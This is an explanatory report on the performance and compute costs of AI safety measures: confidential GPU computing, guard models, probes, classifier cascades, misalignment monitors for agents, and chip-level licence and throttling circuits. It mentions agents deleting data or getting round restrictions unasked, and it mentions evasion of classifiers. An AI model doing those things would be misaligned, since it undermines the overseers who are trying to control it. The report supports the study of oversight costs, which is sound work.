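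A CUDA context is a program's session with the GPU. Copies run one at a time within a context but can run in parallel across contexts. On the RTX Pro 6000, 24 contexts reached about 35 GB a second, compared with about 5 GB a second for one. However, opening eight contexts, reserving their memory and closing them again takes 9.4 seconds. The fastest method does this before and after the load, so its 8.4-second load time excludes several seconds of preparation.

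Yin and Wang measured both loading times, 287 and 8.4 seconds, in confidential mode, and call the difference a 34-fold slowdown. They give no loading time for normal mode, so their test doesn't show how much time confidential mode adds.

A provider with many rarely used models may keep one on the GPU and swap in another when someone requests it. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, using one H100 and three models of 7 or 8 billion weights. In each 20-minute run, the server received requests for 50-token replies and grouped those for the same model to reduce swaps.

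Throughput was 45% to 70% higher in normal mode than in confidential mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31% to 41%. With a limit of 40 seconds, about 70% of requests finished in time in normal mode and 50% in confidential mode. With a limit of 80 seconds, more than 90% finished in time in both modes.

Once a model was on the GPU, it processed requests equally fast in both modes, so the loss came from slower loading. Even in normal mode, the GPU spent less than half its time processing requests. Longer replies would have reduced the percentage loss because the GPU would have done more work per load. A loader like the one Yin and Wang built might also recover much of the loss, though neither study tested this.

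### Starting a confidential server

A confidential server has more to do before it loads a model. Its virtual machine must boot, and software must check the attestation reports from the processor and the GPU. In NVIDIA's reference design, the model stays encrypted until those checks succeed and a key service releases the decryption key. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure these steps on the B200, so the available figures come from other systems.

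*Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) reports that a confidential virtual machine took about 8.3 seconds to boot, compared with 3.7 seconds for an ordinary one. The extra steps include generating a key, encrypting the memory and measuring the software for the attestation report. Earlier tests cited in *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) found increases of up to 231% on AMD processors and 394% on Intel ones.

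Boot time also depends on the design of the virtual machine. *Reducio* (2026) lists boot times from 325 milliseconds to 6.8 seconds for four confidential systems. None of these figures includes a GPU. A GPU server usually has far more memory to prepare, so it may take longer to boot.

Checking a processor's report typically takes less than 10 milliseconds, according to work cited in *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines*, so verifying the GPU probably took most of the 1.16 seconds mentioned earlier for a processor and an H200 together. To verify the GPU, the software has to check its certificates, ask an Nvidia service whether any have been revoked, and download reference measurements to compare with the GPU's report.

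The delay could be longer in production, because Schambach and colleagues had stored Intel's certificates before the test. They also skipped one signature check, since their processor was a pre-production model, and skipped some GPU measurements that their software didn't recognise.

These delays hardly matter to a server that runs for days, since even a five-minute start once a day takes up only 0.35% of the time. They matter more to a provider that starts servers when demand jumps or a machine fails, because it has to make users wait or keep spare servers running.

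### Fixed groups of GPUs

Cloud customers who use confidential computing can rent only certain sets of GPUs. On an eight-GPU B300 server, Yin and Wang found 15 fixed partitions: the whole server, two groups of four, four pairs and eight single GPUs. A customer whose model needs five GPUs therefore has to rent all eight. Activating a partition takes 10 to 20 seconds.

Idle GPUs can also be split between groups in a way that makes them harder to rent. If two customers each rent one GPU, in different groups of four, six GPUs are idle but nobody can rent four together. Hopper servers were even less flexible, because a customer who wanted several confidential GPUs had to take all the GPUs in the server.

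Yin and Wang ran two customers on separate pairs of GPUs at the same time and confirmed that each could see only its own pair. They also started groups of four, but didn't run a model on them. A software bug prevented them from testing all eight.

The routing software mentioned earlier is a host program called Fabric Manager, which creates the partitions by programming the switches between the GPUs. Customers can see whether the links are working, but they can't yet check the program's settings or the routes it has set up, so they have to trust the operator. An operator who changed the routes could misdirect or interrupt traffic, though encryption should keep the contents unreadable.

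To close this gap, Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that customers can verify and signing the routes it creates. Most of that work would probably happen when a partition starts, so it should have little effect on throughput.

### Several servers, newer chips and other makers

Network cards can normally read and write GPU memory directly, but Nvidia blocks this in confidential mode. Data for a GPU in another server has to pass through both servers' processors, so it crosses the slow encrypted link between processor and GPU twice.

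This is a particular problem for prefill-decode disaggregation, in which one group of GPUs reads the prompts and another writes the replies. Every new request's KV cache has to move from the first group to the second. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the effect, but at the 10 GB a second they found for one B200, a 1.1 GiB cache would take about 0.12 seconds per crossing, or 0.24 seconds in total if the two crossings don't overlap.

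Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation could avoid some of these delays. According to the technical description *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform*, the enclave covers a whole rack of 72 GPUs and encrypts the links between all its chips. The rack supports trusted I/O, so data may no longer need a bounce buffer. Each GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes a second with the others, twice as much as a Blackwell GPU.

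In December 2026, NVIDIA advertised "near-native performance" for these racks on its product page and referred readers to its performance article for details. The measurements in that article come from the B300.

Measurements on other makers' accelerators are also lacking. VentureBeat names AMD's Helios, which uses open standards, as an alternative to Nvidia's encrypted racks. According to elsiejang1's newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's AI chips (TPUs) did not yet support confidential computing when the article was written.

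## Safety classifiers and monitors that run beside the model

A safety classifier can add less than 1% to the compute used for inference or nearly double it, depending mostly on how much traffic a second model has to read. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers added 23.7% in 2025. The version it described in January 2026 adds roughly 1%, because a screen that uses very little compute clears about 95% of traffic.

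### Guard models and probes

A guard model is a separate language model that labels text as harmful or harmless. A guard that checks prompts does nearly all its work in prefill, because it reads its instructions and the prompt but writes only a single token that means "allow" or "block". In the system *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes, about 93% of the tokens the guard reads are fixed instructions, whose results the server can keep in its KV cache. At 5 to 50 requests a second, the median delay was 19 to 25 milliseconds and the 90th percentile was 57 to 61.

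A probe scores the main model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, so it doesn't need a second model. It learns to do this from labelled examples. Only the company running the model can use a probe, because customers of a closed model never see its activations.

A provider can also retrain a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier, reusing the earlier layers' computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared this option with probes and with guard models of four sizes, which needed 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as the main model. The retrained layer needed about 4% and detected harmful prompts slightly better than the 25% guard. The best probes needed 0.1% to 3% and performed between the 2% and 9% guards. Some of these percentages are only illustrative, because Anthropic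 keeps the model's design secret. The researchers didn't test the classifiers against people trying to evade them.

### What a cascade costs

Suppose a cascade's first screen costs *c*₁ per request, its second stage costs *c*₂, and the screen escalates a share *f* of requests to the second stage. Then:

average cost per request = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

Cunningham and colleagues count only harmless requests in *f*, on the assumption that harmful ones are a negligible share of real traffic.

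An earlier cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* had a screen that cost about a third as much as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per request, the cascade costs:

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

That is less than half the cost of running the second stage on every request. But the screen accounts for 77% of the total, so escalating fewer requests would save little. Even with no escalations, the cost would be 0.33.

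Anthropic then replaced the screen with a probe, which adds almost no compute, and the escalated share fell to 5.5%. The overhead falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold reduction Anthropic reports. The formula assumes that escalated conversations are of average length. If they are longer, it underestimates the second stage's compute.

Monitoring everything with a model as capable as the main one could double the cost of inference, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Google's probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. Its cascade accepts the probe's result when the score is very high or very low, and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model. One version made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Because the probe adds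 almost nothing to the cost, Flash must have done about 2% of the work it would have done without the probe.

The later stages can be extensions of a probe instead of language models. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary probe and adds terms that multiply activations together, so the classifier can respond to combinations of them. The classifier computes the extra terms only while its classification is uncertain. On average, this performed about as well as computing every term for every prompt, while using only slightly more weights per prompt than the ordinary probe.

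### Why a probe costs almost nothing

*Constitutional Classifiers++* works out the cost for a model with 27 billion weights and 46 layers, each of which passes on 4,096 numbers. A probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per number:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

The main model needs about 54 billion operations per token, and the probe adds about 0.0007% to that. A guard model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe.

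Decode is limited mainly by memory reads, but the probe adds little to those either. At two bytes each, its weights take up 377 kilobytes, compared with 54 gigabytes for the main model. The probe can keep a running average of its scores, a single number per conversation, instead of storing old activations.

Most of the cost is engineering. Google found that training probes on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training them on short ones, because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. It instead designed probes that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones.

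A provider may also have to retrain the probe whenever it changes the model. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted probes to the base versions of four small models and tested them on the instruction-tuned versions. Three of the probes worked nearly as well as newly fitted ones. On the fourth model, a Gemma model, the old probe detected 17.5% of harmful prompts, while a new probe detected 75.1%.

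### Anthropic's route from 23.7% to about 1%

The 23.7% figure in *Constitutional Classifiers* is an estimate of computing cost, not a measured slowdown. It comes from applying estimated costs per input and output token to a random sample of traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Two classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled.

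*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four later systems:

| System | Computation, relative to the first row | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Reading the prompt and reply together made the classifier more accurate but required more compute. The first cascade then cut compute by a factor of 5.4. A newer second-stage model and better serving software account for a factor of about 3, and the cascade itself for a factor of less than 2. The probe brought the largest further reduction.

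A cascade can also reduce wrongful refusals, because the screen escalates suspicious conversations instead of refusing them. The screen can therefore be oversensitive without annoying users. In the final system, the verdict on an escalated conversation combines the probe's and the classifier's scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

The tests show no sign that the lower cost came from weaker protection. Paid testers found 0.019 serious failures per thousand attempts with the first system in the table and 0.005 with the last. The 0.005 figure is based on a single failure in about 198,000 attempts, so the true rate is uncertain.

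Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* summarizes the change as a drop in added computation from 23.7% to roughly 1% and in refusals of harmless queries from 0.38% to 0.05%. Both comparisons somewhat overstate the improvement. The 1% is an estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, which belongs to a larger and more expensive line of models than Sonnet. The same classifier would probably add a higher percentage of computation to Sonnet 4.5, the model it was guarding. The first row of the table shows that refusals had already fallen to 0.073% before Anthropic introduced the cascade.

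The 0.05% refusal rate, or one refusal per 2,000 queries, comes from a month-long trial on live traffic that ended on January 1, 2026. At that rate, refusals could interrupt up to 1% of tasks for an agent that makes 20 calls per task.

### How long each kind of check takes

Llorente-Saguer timed three guard models on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU from 2020, and a probe on a laptop GPU. The last column gives the share of harmful prompts each one caught with its threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate.

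| Screen | Delay | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion weights | 50 ms | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion weights | 74 ms | 93.2% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion weights | 90 ms | 30.4% |
| Probe, sharing the main model's pass | 4 ms | 79.7% |
| Probe, with a model pass of its own | 26 ms | 79.7% |

The probe was fast but missed a fifth of the harmful prompts, while the best guard missed almost none. The largest guard was both the slowest and the least accurate, so size was a poor guide to accuracy. The probes were tested on models with only 0.5 to 1.3 billion weights, so the results may not apply to probes on the models that large providers serve. A 1% false-alarm rate is 20 times Anthropic's refusal rate, and lowering it with a stricter threshold would let more harmful prompts through.

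A B300 running at full speed would finish 377,000 operations in less than a nanosecond, so most of the 4-millisecond delay probably comes from extracting the activations and scoring them in general-purpose software. The delay hardly matters for one check per prompt, but if it held up every decode step, a server with 20-millisecond steps would lose 17% of its throughput. To check replies with little delay, a provider has to build the probe into the serving software so that the scores stay on the GPU. This is even more important in confidential mode, where copying small results to the CPU is slow.

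### Classifiers on ordinary processors

Some classifiers don't need a GPU at all. They count words and short strings of characters, then apply a formula learned from examples. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, compared several of these with small GPU models. They tested each on attacks similar to its training data and on attacks from unfamiliar sources:

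| Classifier | Runs on | Delay | Cost per million requests | Familiar attacks caught | Unfamiliar attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Processor | 3.4 ms | $0.17 | 95.5% | 27.0% |
| LightGBM | Processor | 49.4 ms | $2.77 | 95.9% | 26.0% |
| Mamba-130M | GPU | 24.3 ms | $6.80 | 95.6% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | GPU | 48.5 ms | $13.54 | 97.1% | 66.5% |

The slowest CPU classifier, a random forest, took 67 milliseconds. So CPU classifiers aren't always faster than GPU models, and part of the saving comes from the low price of the machines they run on.

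The 80-fold cost difference between the first and last rows is probably too large. Majhi and colleagues multiplied the delay of a single request by a machine's hourly rent, as if the machine handled one request at a time. A GPU can batch requests, which would lower its cost per request. They also priced smaller machines than the ones they timed.

Mamba's 97.5% on the unfamiliar test set also needs a caveat, because a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The set contained 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts, and from the reported precision, Mamba seems to have flagged about 40 of the harmless ones.

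Majhi and colleagues also built a cascade of a pattern filter, a classifier that runs on the processor, and Mamba. On familiar traffic, only 1.9% of prompts reached the GPU. On unfamiliar traffic, 20% did, but the processor classifier passed 72% of the attacks as safe with enough confidence that they never reached Mamba. A low *f* in the cost formula can therefore mean that the screen is efficient or that it misses most of the harm. A provider has to measure how many harmful requests the screen lets through, as well as how many requests it escalates.

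### Blocking, streaming and checking afterwards

How much a classifier delays users depends on when the provider waits for its result. A classifier that runs before the main model adds its whole running time to the time to first token. The provider can instead run both at once and hold back the first token until the classifier finishes, which adds no delay if the classifier finishes before prefill does. The only wasted compute is the prefill of prompts that the classifier then blocks, which is tiny if it blocks one in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues note that a cascade adds delay, but only for the small share of prompts that reach the second stage.

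Replies are harder to check because users expect to read them as the model writes them. At 20 tokens a second, a 500-token reply takes 25 seconds to generate. If a guard had to check the whole reply before the user saw any of it, the wait for the first words would grow from about a second to nearly half a minute.

The output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* scores, after every token, how likely the full reply is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the server stops the reply. The server can't withdraw text the user has already read, so the classifier has to detect harmful replies early. It also has to avoid even brief false alarms, because a single one ends a harmless reply.

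*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) gives timings for this kind of check. The guard scores one token while the main model writes the next, so it delays the reply only if its step takes longer than the model's. On an H100, a step took 22.2 milliseconds for one reply and 23.7 for 64 replies at once. That is fast enough for chat, which usually aims for a new token every 50 to 100 milliseconds. It would be too slow for a server that writes a token every 12 milliseconds, as in one of the B200 tests described earlier. The later Anthropic classifiers check tokens in small groups, which reduces the number of steps.

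In batches of 64 replies, the guard handles 2,705 tokens a second on an H100. A B300 writing 4,500 tokens a second would need two of these H100s beside it, a large overhead. But the step time rose by only 7% between one reply and 64, so bigger batches should reduce the overhead considerably. The guard spends most of each step submitting kernels to the GPU, and it didn't use CUDA graphs, which would reduce that time. Without them, a small guard like this could slow down sharply in confidential mode.

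A provider can also check conversations afterwards, for instance by running a monitor over the action log. This adds no delay, and the provider can check only a sample or run the checks in large batches when its GPUs would otherwise be idle. But by then the user has the reply, so the provider can only respond, for example by suspending an account. That may be enough to catch someone who needs many conversations to do harm, but it is too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

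For agents, the provider therefore has reason to block at the tool call. If each check takes 75 milliseconds, 20 checks add 1.5 seconds to a task. If the task consists of 20 model calls of 3 seconds each, that lengthens it by 2.5%.

### Monitoring agents for misalignment

Unlike the classifiers described so far, which look for harmful users, a misalignment monitor looks for harmful behaviour by the model itself, such as an agent deleting data or getting around a restriction without being asked to. The monitor usually has to process more text, because a command can look harmless without the context of the user's request and the agent's earlier actions.

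OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, dated September 3, states that the company monitors all tool-using inference in the model's external deployment for misalignment, "with significant compute cost". It does not specify that cost as a percentage, the size of the monitoring model, or whether a screen that uses less compute runs first.

OpenAI describes the external monitor as parallel to its internal one, which reads an agent's full record, including its reasoning. If the external monitor also reads the full record, using a model close to Astra in size, the cost could approach the doubling that Google's researchers mention. A smaller monitor or a cascade would cost far less. Anthropic's 1% is a poor guide here because its classifiers look for help with a few kinds of weapons, a narrower task than judging whether an agent has stayed within its instructions.

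### A chip for guard models

Small guard models use GPUs inefficiently. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured a 1.7-billion-weight model on a B300. They attributed more than a millisecond per token to software and kernel submissions, on top of the time spent reading memory. When serving one user, the GPU used about 1,100 times the energy needed for the arithmetic alone.

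Their company, Exstill, has designed a chip to sit beside the main accelerator and run small models. The chip has a single model architecture built into its circuits, so kernels don't need to be submitted, and it keeps the weights and KV caches on the chip. The weights can be replaced, so a provider could load a retrained guard model without buying new hardware. The chip doesn't enforce anything by itself, unlike circuits that limit or license a chip's use.

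Exstill reports that its guard models would return a verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than on a B300 GPU. The more accurate guard has 4 billion weights. Its F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, comes within one point of the strongest open guard's, and it flags fewer than half as many harmless prompts as that guard does.

Nobody has manufactured the chip yet. Its speed and energy figures come from the maker's simulations of the circuits, whereas the B300 figures were measured with standard vLLM. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that carefully tuned GPU software would roughly halve the chip's advantage.

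Even if the simulations are right, chat users wouldn't notice a check taking 1 millisecond instead of about 38, and the change would make no difference at all if the guard runs during prefill. An agent that waits for 20 checks in a row would save about 0.7 seconds.

The saving in money is harder to judge because Exstill gives no price and its comparisons cover at most 16 users per GPU. Going from one user to 16 already reduced the B300's energy per token by 65%, and a large provider could batch far more than 16 guard requests. Memory also limits how many conversations each chip can hold. The smaller design holds 12 conversations of 16,000 tokens, and the larger one, which runs the more accurate guard, holds four. A provider checking 128 replies of that length as they stream would need 11 of the smaller chips or 32 of the larger ones.

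## Checks built into the chip

The circuits for an on-chip check would usually take up less than 1% of a large AI chip, and some designs need no new silicon at all. How much these checks would slow the chip in normal use is mostly unknown, because nearly all of them exist only on paper or in simulation. The larger burdens are probably testing the circuits, sealing the hardware against tampering, issuing licences and waiting years for new chips to replace old ones.

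### Licences checked by thousands of small circuits

Petrie's security blocks, which stop a chip that lacks a current licence, are small because each does little. A block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licence issuer, and checks the signature on the licence that comes back. The licence is valid only for that random number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence.

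Most of a block's circuitry is for checking the signature, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

This estimate assumes that the blocks' share of the transistors equals their share of the chip's area, which is only roughly right because memory cells pack transistors more tightly than logic does. It also leaves out the wiring that carries random numbers and licences across the chip. Even if the true figure were twice as high, the blocks would take up only 1% of the chip.

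Petrie does not estimate the effect on speed. Each block controls something simple but essential, such as a switch that sends data left or right, so it sits in the path of the chip's normal work. Adding a gate to the chip's slowest path may require a slower clock for the whole chip. Petrie therefore suggests placing blocks where signals arrive with time to spare. But security requires every useful path, including the slow ones, to pass through several blocks. Only a real chip layout would show whether designers can satisfy both requirements.

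The licences also add work outside the chip. Petrie assumes two licences per block per day when calculating the odds of a repeated random number. With 10,000 blocks per chip and a million chips, the authority would have to sign about 230,000 licences a second. Each chip would receive only about 1.3 MB of signatures a day, since a typical signature takes 64 bytes. Restarts are more of a problem, because a chip needs a complete new set of licences each time it powers on.

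Petrie also proposes mixing several kinds of block, so that one flaw can't unlock the whole chip. One kind stores 10,000 secret bits, requires each licence to reveal 50 of them, and uses no cryptography. The extra kinds take up little area, but engineers have to design, test and audit each one separately.

### A licence in firmware

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) describes a licence check that could be added to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip itself. The chip must reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, block a return to older versions, and have some permanent memory that the owner can't easily change. The H100 seems to have all three features already.

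The licence is a small signed file that names one chip and allows it a set number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about eight days at 1.41 GHz, the clock speed of Nvidia's older A100. The chip counts down as it runs and stops at zero unless it has another licence. Comparing a counter with a limit should hardly affect speed, although Petrie didn't test this.

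The permanent memory is a tighter constraint. To prevent reuse, the chip has to record each licence it has used, and Petrie guesses that it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits could accept eight-day licences for a little over two years. Longer licences would make the memory last longer, but they would also let an owner keep using the chip for longer after the regulator stopped issuing them. Turning the chip off wastes the rest of the current licence.

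The firmware check adds less overhead than the security blocks because there is only one of it, but a single check is also easier to defeat. An attacker can disturb the chip's voltage while it checks the firmware's signature, and the check may then wrongly pass. With security blocks, the attacker would have to defeat most of the thousands of circuits without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie argues that physical attacks on the firmware would still be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, which may be enough against smugglers.

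### A processor that inspects the traffic

A licence controls only whether a chip runs. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee proposals would use a separate processor, called the guarantee processor, to check the work itself. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour a design in which everything entering or leaving the accelerator passes through an interlock. The guarantee processor can read the data there, stop it, or control who can decrypt it, so its checks don't depend on the accelerator reporting its own work accurately.

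Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing cores on a Blackwell GPU, which requires about 0.5% of the GPU's computing power. The processor could then recalculate random samples and compare the results.

Encrypting the traffic could require more. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations per byte and compare the total with the H100's peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

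| Traffic to encrypt | Data per second | Share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| To the processor and the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |
| To other GPUs | 900 GB | 3% |
| To the GPU's own memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |

These figures roughly indicate the size and energy use of the encryption circuits, but they are a poor guide to how much the circuits would slow the chip. The H100 reaches its peak rate only when multiplying matrices, and encryption is a different kind of work. Dedicated circuits would need less energy, and they can prepare most of the encryption before the data arrives, so the added delay could be close to zero. But badly placed encryption can slow inference much more than the table implies, as it does when data is copied in GPU confidential mode.

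In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) calls the performance loss from inspecting all the traffic an open question that the published literature had not addressed as of April 2026. One reason is that the loss depends on unsettled design choices, such as whether the processor reads a copy of the traffic, which need not cause delay, or holds each message until it has been checked, which adds time to every exchange.

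For inference on several GPUs, those delays could add up. In the earlier example of a 60-layer model on eight GPUs, an interlock that delayed each exchange by 1 microsecond would add 0.12 milliseconds to every decode step and reduce single-user throughput by 2%.

Petrie and Aarne prefer to put an interlock on the network card, because other companies could replace the card without redesigning the accelerator. A network card handles up to 100 GB a second, far less than the links between GPUs. When a model fits on one server, little of its traffic passes through the card, so the slowdown should be small, but the guarantee processor could also check little of the work. The processor could instead read the GPU's memory directly, but Nvidia's confidential mode blocks outside devices from doing so. Using both safeguards would require Nvidia to change that mode.

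Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that an acceptable increase in cost would be 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require the checks and 20% if political leaders strongly support them. These are design targets, and no test has shown which of them a working system would meet.

### Counting the work

Metering records how much computing a chip has done. The H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on its links. According to Ansari, chipmakers could adapt these by adding logic that stops the chip at a licensed limit. This is the cheapest of the three metering designs Ansari compares. It is also the weakest, because firmware can access the counters, which engineers built to find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

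Ansari's other two options are the security blocks and the guarantee processor. The blocks have no single point of failure, but they are spread across the chip and exposed. A guarantee processor is easier to seal in an enclosure, but an attacker only has to defeat that one device. Ansari suggests using the existing counters where providers cooperate with a domestic regulator, and enclosed guarantee processors to verify international agreements.

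A limit on clock cycles is used up over time, whether or not the chip is busy. If the limit is on operations instead, only arithmetic counts towards it, and decode does little arithmetic. Two providers with the same number of chips could therefore use up an operations allowance at very different rates.

Metering work that spans several chips requires more data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator keep a list of every other accelerator whose results could have contributed to its own, with the operations each has done, and send the list with its data. Each entry takes about 28 bytes. For a million accelerators, the list would take about 30 MB, which they consider small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange in training. For eight GPUs serving a model, the list would take about 224 bytes, less than 0.1% of the 260-kilobyte exchange in the earlier tensor-parallel example.

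Petrie and Aarne assume that a log of every kernel would record 10 kernels a second at 1 KB each, or 10 KB a second per accelerator. That kernel rate is far too low for inference. In the small B200 test described earlier, the processor seems to have made about 185 submissions in each 4.5-millisecond step, or 41,000 a second. At 1 KB per submission, the log for one GPU would grow by 41 MB a second, or about 3.5 TB a day. Decode repeats almost the same sequence at every step, so a sensible log would store the sequence once and count repetitions.

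### Slowing a chip on purpose

A control could slow a chip down instead of stopping it completely. Ma and Forzani (2026) describe four circuits for this in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* and simulate them on a model of the A100. The circuits are meant for cases where an AI agent may be misbehaving but nobody is sure enough to shut down the whole machine.

Three of the circuits restrict the L2 cache, which keeps recently used data on the chip, close to all the computing cores. One shrinks the cache, one delays its responses and one limits how often it responds. The fourth circuit restricts shared memory, a smaller and faster store inside each core.

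Ma and Forzani give the size of each circuit in flip-flops, which are circuits that store one bit. The slowdowns below are for the strongest setting, an eighth of the normal resource or eight times the normal delay:

| Control | Added flip-flops | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 5,120 | 80% | 3% |
| Slower L2 response | 10,680 | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer L2 responses | 10,400 | 66% | 19% |
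| Less access to shared memory | 0 | 63% | 17% |

Ma and Forzani put each control at under about 10,000 flip-flops, though two of the four slightly exceed that. All four together need 26,200 flip-flops, or about a million transistors at a generous 40 per flip-flop, compared with 400 million for the security blocks. The count leaves out the other logic in the controls and whatever decides when to use them. A control that acts only on a signed command needs a circuit to check the signature, much like the one in a security block.

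Prefill and decode are affected differently because they use the cache differently. Prefill reuses the same data many times, so a smaller cache forces it to fetch that data again from main memory. But it has enough other calculations in progress to keep working during a slow response. Decode has little else to do while it waits, so a slow response delays it directly.

The slow-response control has less effect on attention during decode, because the speed of that step depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read its main memory. Conversations in the simulated workloads averaged about 2,000 tokens, and attention took little of the total time. Agents often have much longer conversations, where attention takes a larger share of the time, so the control might slow them less.

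The cache and memory controls are also fairly selective. They slowed the language model far more than they slowed most of six other GPU programs, which covered areas such as graphics and scientific computing. Turning off computing cores slowed nearly every program.

A control's circuits switch in one clock cycle after a command arrives. Prefill then settles at its new speed within about 5,000 cycles if the control restricts shared memory, or about 80,000 if it shrinks the cache. Ma and Forzani convert the longer time to about 50 milliseconds, but 80,000 cycles at 1.41 GHz is about 57 microseconds.

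These slowdowns, including the 80% loss, are the intended effect of triggering a control, so a provider that never triggers one avoids them. The provider still bears the burden of the added circuits, any slowdown while the control is inactive, and false alarms. Ma and Forzani estimate only the circuits. They report no measurements of inactive controls, power use or the area of a finished design. Two of the controls place a buffer on the route to or from the cache. If that added even one cycle to every trip, decode would slow down, but probably by less than 1%, because a trip takes roughly 200 cycles on an A100.

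The effect of false alarms is easier to estimate. If they caused an 80% slowdown for one hour in every thousand, the provider would lose 0.08% of its throughput over time. During that hour, however, users would notice the slowdown, and the provider would need five machines to do the work of one.

Ansari describes a scheme in which a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. The scheme doesn't slow chips with valid licences. But if a fault at the licensing authority left a provider's chips without licences for one day a year, the provider would lose about 0.3% of its annual capacity, all on that day.

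### Two circuits with estimates for normal use

Research on related problems shows how much overhead a monitoring circuit can add while it runs. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that detects when an attacker has changed bits in a model's weights. It collects statistics on the numbers passing through each layer, and a tiny neural network on the chip classifies them as normal or abnormal.

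*DataGuard* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) enforces a privacy rule during training. Its circuits tag each block of data and let results leave the chip only if the hardware has added enough random noise to hide any individual's records. An extended version also controls which records the training program can use.

| Circuit | Added area | Slowdown in normal use | Added energy |
|---|---|---|---|
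| BARE-AI | 3.4% to 3.9% | 9.3% to 11.9% | 2.4% to 2.6% |
| DataGuard | 0.01% | 0.09% to 0.20% | About 0.1%, for memory access |
| DataGuard, extended | 0.05% | 0.31% to 0.55% | 0.6% to 0.8%, for memory access |

BARE-AI's average slowdown is 10.2%. The neural network needs only about six clock cycles to produce a result, so most of the delay probably comes from gathering the statistics. With 20 counters, the slowdown falls to 6.3% and the monitor still detects 93.6% of attacks. For language models, the energy overhead is closer to 3%, and detection is generally less reliable than for image models.

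The two designs have very different overheads because they run their checks in different places. DataGuard's tags take up at most 4 bytes for every 512 bytes of data, and the chip usually fetches them while it is calculating. Decode has less calculation to overlap with these fetches, but a 1-byte tag for every 512 bytes would add only 0.2% to the data read from memory, so a similar tagging scheme for inference might still add little overhead.

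Neither set of figures transfers directly to a large GPU. Rahaman and colleagues designed their monitor for a 28-nanometre manufacturing process, but they compared it with a small accelerator whose size they scaled from an older chip. Sanjaya and colleagues simulated four accelerators, including Google's TPUv3, and write that their method doesn't work on GPUs, whose caches it can't track. Still, the results show that the area a check takes up doesn't predict how much it slows the chip. BARE-AI's percentage slowdown is nearly three times the percentage of chip area it occupies, and DataGuard's is about ten times or more.

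### Why area is a poor guide to total cost

A check that takes up half a per cent of a chip's area probably adds little to the cost of the silicon. But if it has to resist tampering by the chip's owner, it also needs engineers, auditors, a physical enclosure and an organisation to look after the keys.

Petrie and Aarne estimate the work for an outside team to develop a guarantee processor and the system around it:

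| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Enclosure that reveals tampering | 2 to 10 |
| Study of existing network cards | 2 to 4 |
| Design of the guarantee processor | 10 to 40 |
| Language for describing AI workloads, with checks | About 20 |
| Tools to translate GPU programs into that language | About 4 |
| Automatic checks of basic rules | 4 |
| Checks of more complex rules | 10 or more |

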